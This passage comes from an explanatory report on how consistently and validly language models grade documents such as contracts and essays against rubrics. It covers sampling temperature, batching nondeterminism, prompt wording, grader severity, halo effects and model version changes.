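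They published two standard deviations, but neither measures how much a grade changes when someone repeats the same prompt on the same policy. All the scores together had a mean of 2.87 and a standard deviation of 0.86, and the average score per run had a standard deviation of 0.59. Both figures pool all the policies and prompts, so they include real differences between good and bad policies and the effect of asking the model to think like an investor. Neither figure is comparable with the 0.63 for the storage contract.

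GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its scores are little guide to how a current model would grade. The problem with the criteria is more lasting because it comes from the design. A grader that generates new criteria in every run can vary both in which criteria it uses and in how it applies them. A fixed rubric keeps the criteria the same, but the grader can still apply them differently from run to run.

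### Steady on facts, less steady on judgements

The remaining variation depends heavily on the question. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, gave three freely available models the same grading tasks three times each, with the same prompt and settings. In one task, the model decided whether a summary of a news article was factually consistent with the article. In another, it read two chatbot conversations and chose the better one or called a tie. The table shows each model's alpha across its own three runs.

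| Model | Is the summary consistent with the article? | Which conversation is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Every model was more consistent on the factual question than on the preference. Qwen 3, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Extra runs, up to ten in some early trials, did not significantly change the results.

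A third task, which looks more like grading with a rubric, asked for grades from 1 to 5 on four qualities of a summary. DeepSeek and Qwen agreed well with themselves on coherence and factual consistency, but all three models had very low alphas on fluency. The models may have had trouble judging fluency, or most of the summaries may have been about equally fluent. Similar fluency would make alpha low even for a fairly steady grader, as with the five similar contracts.

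The same pattern is stronger in legal questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) reports a test in which a researcher ran each of a set of legal tasks 1,000 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, with settings chosen to make the output as consistent as possible. Answers counted as consistent if their conclusions and reasoning matched, even if the wording differed. The ranges below run from the least to the most consistent model.

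| Task | Simple version | Complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Legal knowledge (multiple choice) | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Legal analysis (applying principles to new facts) | 62–92% | 17–61% |
| Legal research (finding and citing authorities) | 21–75% | below 26% |

Grading a contract for even-handedness most resembles the task in the middle row. The complex versions had more and longer subtasks, so grading three values and a dozen criteria in one prompt would probably produce less consistent answers than using a series of short prompts. The percentages may overstate how much the grade alone would vary, since two runs can both give a 3 for different reasons. But an organisation that has to defend its decision to a supplier would also care about the reasons.

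Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested only whether a model reached the same conclusion each time. They took 500 decisions by US federal appeals courts in which one of the three judges had dissented. A separate language model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side, and changed the names. The researchers then asked three models which party should win, 20 times per question, at temperature 0, which should make a model's choice of words least random. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest.

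Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which didn't allow a temperature of 0, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received. The test is severe because the cases are hard, each question is repeated many times, and one differing answer is enough to fail. For GPT-4o and Gemini, a disproportionate number of the unstable questions had stability just below 100%. The charity's contract would also count as unstable by this test, because its 3s and 4s fall on either side of the pass mark.

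A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. In one of the questions that all three models answered inconsistently, the winning party depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was judged "no more extensive than is necessary". "Necessary" is about as open to interpretation as "fair" or "even-handed", so the charity should expect the same inconsistency wherever its rubric still contains such a word.

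An unstable grade is an unreliable sign that a question is hard. Most questions that one model graded inconsistently got consistent grades from another. All three models were inconsistent on only 24 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 expected if their instabilities were independent. Ten identical grades from one model are therefore weak evidence that a clause is clear.

Narrower criteria make grades more repeatable. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests AI systems that work on software, breaks its rubrics into yes-or-no items that a grader can judge one at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 510 of these items five times each and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, averaged 0.98, so the high agreement doesn't come from most items getting the same verdict.

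*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) tested one grader, GPT-5, on rubrics written by two models. GPT-5 judged 100 items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, five times each. Its verdict varied on 2% of Claude's items and 9% of Qwen's. Both tests concern computer code, where a small item often has a plain answer. "Must the provider warn the customer directly at least 30 days ahead?" resembles such an item, unlike "Does the customer have a fair chance to avoid the burden?"

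Repeatability can still be good when a model grades on a scale instead of answering yes or no. In *iRULER* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded essays five times on a fixed rubric at temperature 0. Alpha was at least 0.82 on every criterion and 0.95 on the total. The total was steadier because variations on separate criteria partly cancelled out. A document's grade for even-handedness can therefore change from run to run even when its overall grade is steady.

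### Models of 2025 and 2026

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of rubric grading. It had four systems grade 572 CVs against job descriptions, seven times each. The rubric had seven fixed criteria, including skills, experience and education, and a formula combined the grades into a score from 0 to 100. Two of the systems, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, are ordinary language models. The other two, JEV and Laya, are "decision models", which assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers without writing text.

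| System | Standard deviation of a CV's score | Fit/unfit labels that differ from the CV's usual label | Places on the shortlist of five that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.5 | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The scores barely changed between runs, but the shortlists changed a good deal more. Luna's 4.1 points out of 100 correspond to about 0.16 on a scale from 1 to 5, although averaging over seven criteria makes that figure smaller. Ul Haq and colleagues compared each run's top five with the five CVs that had the best average score over all seven runs. A typical run left out about one and a half of those five with Luna and nearly one with Sol. Ties at the cut-off account for part of this, because the two language models gave coarser scores. The rest comes from candidates whose scores were so close that a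 point or two changed their order.

School marking gives a similar result. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash marked 435 geometry papers four times each, on 28 criteria worth a total of 40 points. The average mark stayed between 15.09 and 15.18, but only 49.0% of the students got the same total in all four runs. The gap between a student's highest and lowest totals averaged about one point. The pass or fail result was the same in every run for 94.7% of the students and varied for the other 23.

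A steady average over many documents is therefore poor evidence that any one of them would get the same grade twice. A low overall rate of changed verdicts is poor evidence too, since the changes fall mainly on close cases. An erratic grader would change few verdicts for an organisation whose contracts nearly all score 1 or 5, and even a good grader would change many if the contracts clustered around the pass mark.

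Newer models are clearly better at questions that a rule can settle. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) gave models a legal dispute about an accident, varying the court, the place of the accident and how much sympathy a party attracted. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally required outcome in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of cases and GPT-4o in 90%.

A newer or larger model isn't always more consistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had four models choose the better of two chatbot answers, ten times for each pair, at temperature 0. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model of the same generation, changed between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% overall, but about 40% on the pairs where its verdict varied at all. Its ranking of the chatbots still stayed almost the same.

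Older models show the same irregularity. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran twelve models five times at temperature 0 and found agreement of at least 95.54% for every model. The small Gemma 2 9B was more consistent than GPT-4o. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), also at temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini gave identical scores across three runs to only 53.1% of the documents from one writing task. The tasks and scales differ too much to rank the models from these results, so an organisation has to test its own grader's repeatability on its own documents.

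A repeatability test also has to spread its runs over time. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that, in early trials, a model at temperature 0 could answer consistently within a day and still answer differently later in the week. On one case, nine of the first day's ten runs agreed, but six days later all three runs gave the opposite answer. This is only one case, but it shows how ten runs in a single afternoon could miss a change that matters.

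None of these tests of recent models involved judging whether a document was fair. The models' improvement on rule-bound questions gives some reason to expect that they would grade documents against values more consistently than GPT-3.5 did, but the size of the gain is unknown.

### Human graders vary too

Human graders are inconsistent too, as people who favour model grading often point out. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.278 among 80 people who rated the accuracy of the language in second-language writing. It was 0.505 among the 12 raters who remained after a statistical check for erratic marking. People, like models, also agree less as the question moves away from fact. In the data that Haldar and Hockenmaier used, experts grading summaries reached 0.80 on factual consistency, 0.59 on fluency and 0.40 on relevance.

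On the chatbot conversations, alpha was 0.48 between human judges and 0.56 between repeated runs of Qwen 3. These figures aren't comparable, because the first measures whether different people agree and the second measures whether one model repeats its own judgments. A fair comparison with the model's figure would need the same person to judge the same conversation again after forgetting the first verdict, and the collections that Haldar and Hockenmaier studied contain no such repeats. Disagreement between people is fairly compared with disagreement between models. The Thai bar examination study allowed that comparison, and on the questions that the grading regulation covered, examiners agreed with each other just as well as the models did.

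Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose 500 questions on which appeals court judges had disagreed, so a model that answers a tenth of them differently on repeated runs doesn't look bad by comparison. But a divided court publishes the dissent along with the decision, which shows readers that the case was close. A single run of a model gives one answer and one set of reasons, with no sign that the next run might go the other way.

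The National Law Review article argues that human inconsistency tends to follow patterns researchers can identify, such as a link to a judge's political views, while a model's variation between runs is random, with no visible trigger. It concludes that using models adds a new kind of inconsistency for lawyers to manage.

Randomness has one advantage, however, which is that averaging reduces it. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The intraclass correlation was 0.75 for a single run and 0.94 for the average of the five. The second figure follows from the first. If r is the correlation for one run, the correlation for the average of k runs is

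k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

and with r = 0.748 and k = 5 this gives 0.937. Four-fifths of that gain comes from the first two extra runs, since the average of three already reaches 0.90.

Averaging repeated grades doesn't remove a consistent lean. The National Law Review article cites research by Anderson, Kling and Stith on American federal courts in 1986–87, which found that the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. Asking the harsher judge to sentence the same defendant again would do little to close that gap. A language model can have a consistent lean too, and ten runs that agree perfectly would not reveal it.

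## Why the grade changes when the document does not

The charity's ten grades for the same request varied mainly because of how a language model chooses each word. Rewording the prompt or switching to another model can also change the grade, but they affect every run the same way, so averaging runs doesn't remove their effect.

### How a model picks a grade

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A grade such as "3" is usually a single token. At each step the model calculates a score for every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

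p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T).

Here exp is the exponential function, the sum covers every possible token, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose a model is about to write the grade for even-handedness.

| Grade | Probability at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |

Halving the temperature squares each probability and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The squares here are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which sum to 0.46, so the grade of 3 gets a probability of 0.36 / 0.46 = 0.78. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most likely token.

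With a pass mark of 4, the contract's chance of passing falls from 30% to 20% and then to zero as the temperature drops. The contract is still just as borderline, but the lower temperature mostly hides the uncertainty. To see it, a user can run the grader several times at temperature 1 or read the probabilities directly. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, users can request the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, although not every model supports every option. Weighting each grade in the table by its probability at T = 1 gives an average grade of 3.2 from a single run. But if the model writes its reasons before the grade, those probabilities depend on the reasons it wrote in that run.

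In an audit of language models as essay markers, Sunkavalli (2026, *LLM Judges as Raters*) measured how much of the variation in scores between runs comes from temperature. The audit's temperature of 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of that variation, depending on the model. Lowering the temperature to 0 moved the average score by at most 9 points out of 1,000, but most of the models still showed some variation between runs.

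### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of additions for every token.

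Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the same large multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same chip, gives exactly the same result each time. This means that a popular explanation for why the order differs between two identical requests is mostly wrong for language models. According to that explanation, the chips do many sums at once and combine the results in whatever order they finish.

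The main cause is batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and it splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch, which varies with how busy the server is. The charity's request may therefore go through slightly different arithmetic at nine in the morning than at midnight, even though no other user's text is used to compute the answer.

The differences are tiny, and at temperature 0 they matter only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". By the thousandth token there were 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

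*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and type of chips can also cause such differences. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent each request alone to keep batching constant, and examined the effect of reusing stored work from an earlier request with the same opening. This reuse changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which can change the arithmetic. A charity that puts the same rubric at the start of every prompt gives the server a long opening to reuse, so its first run of the afternoon could differ slightly from later ones.

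Users of commercial models can seldom tell which of these causes changed a grade. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme often got conflicting answers to the same legal question at temperature 0. They list the order of additions, hardware differences and shifting server loads as possible reasons, but they couldn't test any of them on proprietary models.

### Ways to remove the numerical differences

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. With the better version of the fix, a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

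Other developers adopted the method within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. In one test of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for a prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average. It also accepts a seed, so a user can repeat a run exactly even at a temperature above 0. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a user needs both features because the seed controls the random draw and the fixed order of addition controls the probabilities used in that draw.

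Deterministic modes are slow, which is probably why they haven't come into ordinary use. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could cut a whole server's throughput by 56%, because every other request in the batch had to use the slower operations too. *CoRun* (2026) tries to recover the speed by padding batches to a standard shape, since most of the fast operations give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of a given shape. *Vosti* (2026) adds that consistent arithmetic isn't enough if the software that schedules requests and stores earlier work supplies different inputs.

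An organisation can use these tools if it runs an open model on its own computers. Customers of the large commercial models have less control, and the usual advice to set the temperature to 0 no longer works for many of them:

- OpenAI has deprecated its seed setting, which never guaranteed identical output. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepts only a temperature of 1.
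- Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic launched in September 2026, also requires a temperature of 1. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page from Amazon's cloud service, adds that users can adjust how much effort the model puts into its reasoning but can't turn the reasoning off.
- Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite accept a temperature setting and ignore it, as the software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports in a blog post on Google's migration guide. A program written for an older Gemini model may therefore keep working while its grades become more random.

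Even where the setting works, Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* warns that a small amount of variation is still possible at temperature 0.

For a grader built on one of these models, the practical solution is to run it several times and average the grades. Perfect determinism would have limited value anyway. If the probabilities of a 3 and a 4 are 0.51 and 0.49, a deterministic server at temperature 0 returns a 3 every time, and the charity never learns how close the decision was.

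### How one early word changes the grade

A model that writes its reasons before the grade bases the grade partly on those reasons. Take clause 11 of the original storage contract, on file downloads and retained copies. Suppose the model's reasons are equally likely to open with the downloads or with the copies. It gives user control a 4 with probability 0.7 if it opens with the downloads and 0.2 if it opens with the copies, and otherwise gives a 3. Overall, it gives a 4 in 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 45% of runs.

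At temperature 0 the same contract would always get a 4 after one opening and a 3 after the other. The near-tie came at the first word of the reasons, where a rounding difference was enough to decide which opening the model wrote. By the time it wrote the grade, the choice was no longer close. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this problem is especially marked in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. This early divergence in wording would also explain why Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal expert found nothing unsound in the contradictory answers, since each may follow sensibly from its own opening.

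Asking for the grade before the reasons prevents this, but then the reasons can't inform the grade and only justify it afterwards.

Documents near a boundary suffer most. If a 3 and a 4 are the only plausible grades and d is the score of the 4 minus the score of the 3, the formula for the probabilities at temperature 1 reduces to

probability of a 4 = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

The table shows what happens when some small change, such as a different opening sentence, adds 0.5 to d.

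| Contract | d before | Chance of a 4 before | Chance of a 4 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly a 3 | −4 | 2% | 3% |
| Probably a 3 | −2 | 12% | 18% |
| On the boundary | 0 | 50% | 62% |

The same small change moves the clear case by one percentage point and the borderline case by twelve. Whether this matters to the charity depends on which grades the boundary separates, since a contract whose grade varies between 1 and 2 fails either way.

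### The form of the question

Changing the wording of the question also shifts the scores slightly, but it does so in every run. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how much the form of a question can change a model's judgement about a legal text.

They used 138 invented insurance disputes, each of which turns on the ordinary meaning of a term in the policy. In one, an accident damages a driver's satellite navigation device, and the policy covers "accessories" in the car. They put every dispute to 15 models, 14 of them openly available and the other GPT-4, at temperature 0. Each model got each dispute in nine forms:

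- The plain question asked whether the policy covers the driver, "yes or no", and a variant reversed this to "no or yes".
- Another form asked whether the driver is *not* covered.
- Four forms asked the model whether it agreed or disagreed with a statement that the driver is covered, or is not covered.
- Two forms offered the answers as options A and B, in either order.

The facts, the policy and the legal issue were the same in every form. Across 2,070 combinations of dispute and model (138 disputes and 15 models), the model reached the same conclusion under all nine forms only nine times. GPT-4 was the model in five of those nine combinations.

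That result overstates the problem for a sensibly written rubric. Few people would ask a grader whether it disagrees that someone is not covered, and the models often answered negative questions as if the "not" were missing. Several of the models were also poor judges even when asked the plain question, to which six of them gave the same answer in at least 127 of the 138 disputes.

Purushothama and colleagues also reported results without the four forms that produced the most reversals. The models were then consistent in about a third of the combinations. GPT-4 was consistent on 92 of the 138 disputes, so its answer still changed on a third of them.

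Some of the changes were trivial, such as swapping the two answer options. The models departed from their own majority answer in 39% of cases when option A was "covered" and option B "not covered", and in 24% after the swap.

The form of the question also affected how well the models matched human readers. About 30 people had judged each dispute in an earlier study. After the researchers fitted the cut-off to the human data, GPT-4's answers to the plain yes-or-no question predicted the majority view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Under some of the negative forms, models tended to give "covered" a higher probability when fewer people had chosen that answer.

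Applying a contract term to a set of facts is close to what the charity's grader does. But none of these models was a reasoning model, and they gave one-word answers without any reasoning. Purushothama and colleagues accept that newer models might do better. The GPT-4 part of the experiment is now hard to repeat because OpenAI scheduled that version for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

For the charity, the easiest precaution is to phrase each criterion as a plain, positive question, such as "Can either party change the terms without the other's consent?", and keep that wording. Fixing the wording stops the grade from changing, but the grade may still depend partly on the wording the trustees happened to choose. It also doesn't rule out what Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping", in which someone who wants a particular verdict tries different prompts until one gives it. A manager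 who is keen to sign the storage contract might do this without quite noticing.

A better test is to write several equivalent prompts in advance and use them all. Suppose that ten runs under each of three wordings give the rewritten contract average grades of 3.2, 3.7 and 2.7 for even-handedness. The overall average is still 3.2, but the trustees now know that the grade could easily have been half a point higher or lower if they had used a different wording. Thirty runs under the first wording would have given them a more precise average for that wording, but would not have shown how much the grade depends on the wording.

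### Roles and the order of criteria

Many prompts begin by assigning the model a role, such as "You are an experienced consumer advocate". The role is part of the text the model continues, so it changes the scores of every later token. Freiberger and Buchmann's prompts for grading privacy policies included several such roles.

Whether a role given in the prompt should affect the grade is debatable. A consumer advocate and a provider's lawyer could reasonably disagree about clause 9, so a prompt that assigns the model one of these roles adds a standard that the trustees never wrote into the rubric. If the trustees want contracts judged from the customer's side, they should say so in the rubric, where other people can read it and object.

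The order of the criteria is a clearer example of something that should not affect the grade. When a model grades three values in one reply, it writes the second grade after the first, so the first can influence it. A low grade for even-handedness, with a paragraph of complaints about clause 9, could make a low grade for environmental responsibility more likely. Reversing the order would reverse any such influence. The experiment on insurance disputes shows that the order of two *answers* can change a verdict, but this is only indirect evidence about the order of criteria. Comparing one long reply with several short ones, as Sunkavalli's audit did, gives better evidence.

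### Twelve models marking the same essays

Sunkavalli preregistered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving examination, which has five criteria and a total score from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the models also marked 1,400 English-language school essays. Each model marked each essay three times. Applying a written rubric to a text resembles grading a contract, although these rubrics concern writing quality rather than values.

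The largest difference between the models was in severity, a grader's constant tendency to grade lower or higher than other graders. On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them. That 219-point gap would be almost 0.9 of a grade on the charity's scale from 1 to 5. A contract that averaged 4.2 with the lenient model would average about 3.3 with the severe one and fail.

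The usual way of choosing a grader, by its correlation with human scores, would not have revealed this. All twelve models had similar correlations, between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation measures whether two graders' scores rise and fall together, so it stays the same if one of them takes 200 points off every essay.

Trained markers also differ in severity, but much less than models do. Two of them scored each of the English essays, and their averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale. On the same essays, the averages of the harshest and most lenient of the eleven models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale. Comparing the extremes of eleven models with the gap between two people is unfair, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the markers'.

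A pass mark turns differences in severity into wrong decisions. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the Brazilian essays passed on the human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting Nova Lite's scores by their average offset, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, cut that figure to 10%, but another 16% of the essays then passed despite having failed on the human scores. A single correction can't prevent every wrong decision because a model's severity isn't quite constant. On two of the four sets of English essays, the models graded good essays more harshly than weak ones, and on another set they graded weak essays more harshly.

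The audit also shows how little repeated runs can do. The table divides up the variation in the scores of the Brazilian essays.

| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Differences between the essays and their topics | 60.2% |
| Some models being more severe than others | 16.7% |
| Models disagreeing about particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| Runs of the same model on the same essay | 7.8% |

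Averaging more runs reduces only the last of these. Taking the bottom three rows together, a given essay's score has a standard deviation of about 98 points if the user picks one of the twelve models at random and runs it once, and about 89 points if the user averages ten runs of that model.

The models were reliable by ordinary standards. Differences between essays, rather than between runs, accounted for at least 80% of the variation in scores with a single run for nine models and with two runs for the other three. But on three of the four English sets, even the best model's scores, averaged over three runs, were further from the human scores than the two trained markers' scores were from each other.

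#### Rewording the rubric and changing the scale

Sunkavalli had the models mark some of the essays again with a reworded rubric, and compared the models' severity rankings under the two wordings. For the Brazilian essays, Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.89, so about three of the 55 pairs of models changed order. For the English essays, it was only 0.56, so about twelve pairs did. The most lenient grader under one English rubric may therefore not be the most lenient under another.

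Changing the scale had larger effects. When the models gave some of the Brazilian essays a single score from 0 to 1,000 instead of adding up five scores, one model's severity shifted by 0.79 of the standard deviation of the human scores, or roughly 140 points. Other models shifted less, and some in the opposite direction. The charity would therefore be unwise to assume that 4 out of 5 corresponds to 80 out of 100, or that a correction worked out on one scale will work on the other.

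#### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when an overall impression of a document affects its grades on separate criteria. A model that gives the storage contract a low grade on one criterion because of clause 9 might also mark down its environmental terms, even though clause 9 doesn't concern them.

To measure it, Sunkavalli first removed the part of each score that the essay's overall quality, the model's severity and the criterion's difficulty could explain. If a model judges each criterion separately, the remainders for different criteria should have little correlation. The average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across the models.

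Human markers show the halo effect too. In the preregistered comparison, the models seemed somewhat more prone to it than trained markers, but that comparison set Portuguese essays against English ones. When Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same English essays, no model showed a stronger halo than the more affected of the two human markers. The audit leaves open whether models are worse than people, because the result depends heavily on the method of calculation.

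Marking each criterion in a separate request reduced the effect for five of the six cheaper models that Sunkavalli tried, and the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This is consistent with earlier grades in a reply influencing later ones, although the test didn't vary the order of the criteria. Sunkavalli added this test after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the findings on severity.

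Halo matters when the charity combines its grades. If the errors on three values are equally large and uncorrelated, averaging the three grades cuts the error to √(1/3), or 58% of its original size. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, averaging cuts it only to √((1 + 2 × 0.3) / 3), or 73%. Three low grades from one reply are also weaker evidence than three independent low grades, since a single bad clause may have caused them all.

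### New versions and withdrawn models

For grading purposes, a newer version of a model is a different grader. The audit included five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score for the Brazilian essays changed in all five.

| Change of model | Change in the average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
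| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The changes follow no pattern that would let a user predict the next one. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much more severe in the next. The drop of 133 points is about half a grade on a scale from 1 to 5, enough to make every borderline supplier look worse even if no contract had changed that year.

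In four of the five cases where an update shifted the severity, the agreement with human scores changed too. Regular checks against human scores would therefore have a fair chance of catching such an update. Sunkavalli had expected some updates to shift the severity without changing the agreement, which would make them hard to notice.

Customers may not know when a provider alters the model behind an existing name, and several of the names in the audit were aliases that a provider could redirect. To check for such changes, Sunkavalli sent the same 12 essays to every model at three points during the study. No model's behaviour changed without warning in that period. But Claude Sonnet 4 stopped responding because its provider had classed it as a legacy model and closed it to accounts like Sunkavalli's, so it marked all the Brazilian essays but none of the English ones.

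A grade can depend on the software that runs the model as well as on the model itself. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only that software moved scores on standard tests by up to 16.6 points. The same open model may therefore grade differently depending on which company offers it. The software could also have contributed to the five changes in the table, since Sunkavalli reached every model through Amazon's cloud service and couldn't separate the software's effects from the model's.

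Most commercial models don't last long. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, for shutdown on 11 December 2026. AWS promises to keep Claude Fable 5.1 until at least 1 September 2027, a year after its launch. The charity's storage contract renews every twelve months, so a trustee who compares this year's grade with last year's may be comparing two different models. Using a dated version of a model, where the provider offers one, delays this problem, and regrading a few fixed contracts from time to time would show when a change of model has altered the grades.

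### Which causes averaging removes

| Cause of the change | Does averaging runs remove it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Yes, gradually | A lower temperature, where the model allows it, though this hides close cases |
| Rounding and batching | Partly, if the runs take place at different times | A deterministic mode on the organisation's own server |
| Wording of the prompt | No | Plain, positive questions, and an average over several wordings written in advance |
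| Assigned role | No | No role, with any intended point of view written into the rubric |
| Order of the criteria | No | A separate request for each criterion, or a different order in each run |
| Scale | No | One scale for all documents, and a new calibration if it changes |
| Severity of the model | No | Calibration against documents that people have graded |
| Halo effect | No | A separate request for each criterion, which roughly halved it in one test |
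| New version of the model | No | A dated version, and a new calibration after every change |
| Withdrawal of the model | No | A replacement calibrated before the old model closes, or an open model that the organisation keeps itself |

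## Validity: whether a steady grade is a correct one

Suppose the charity grades all its suppliers' contracts for even-handedness, and the grader gives each of them a 3 in every run. The grades are perfectly repeatable, but the trustees can't learn anything about a contract from its grade. A contract that lets the provider change the terms at will gets the same 3 as one that requires both parties to agree to any change.

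Real graders can come close to this. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five language models write one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the sentences, and trained raters scored 60 of them. Claude gave 59 of the 60 the top score for coherence, typically because it had found no contradiction in them. But when the researchers averaged the scores for each writing model, coherence matched the raters' overall scores better than any of Claude's other measures, with a rank correlation of 0.67. With only five models to rank, a correlation that high could easily be luck.

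A grader can also be right on average even though no single run is dependable, as when three runs give a 2, a 3 and a 4 to a contract that deserves a 3. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) shows that neither the reliability nor the validity of a model judge limits the other, so the charity has to measure both.

Researchers have mostly measured repeatability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that people have adopted model judges faster than anyone has examined their validity. One likely reason is that a repeatability test needs only a grader and some documents, while a validity test also needs correct grades to compare against, and it isn't obvious where to get them.

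### What a correct grade could mean

Clause 11 of the storage contract lets the provider keep copies of the charity's files "for its own business purposes". A careful reader might give the contract a 3 or a 4 for user control. There are at least four ways to decide which grade is correct.

One way to find the correct grade is to ask the trustees who wrote the value statement. The grader stands in for them, so the correct grade is the one they would give after reading the contract carefully. This suits an organisation that grades contracts for its own use. But trustees can misunderstand a contract, and these trustees have already disagreed about clause 4.

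Trained experts would read the contract better. A data protection lawyer knows what "business purposes" allows a provider to do, although legal training doesn't settle how much that should matter to a charity. Experts also disagree widely. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on German law, cites a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average. Only 42% of the grades were within a point of the answer's average.

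The views of the people the contract affects count too, and clients whose details are in the files might give clause 11 a 2. But pooling their views can hide those of a minority. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) used chatbot conversations that people from 13 demographic groups had rated for safety. Four models matched the raters as a whole well enough to replace one of them. When models had to pass within every group, only Gemma 3 12B did, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

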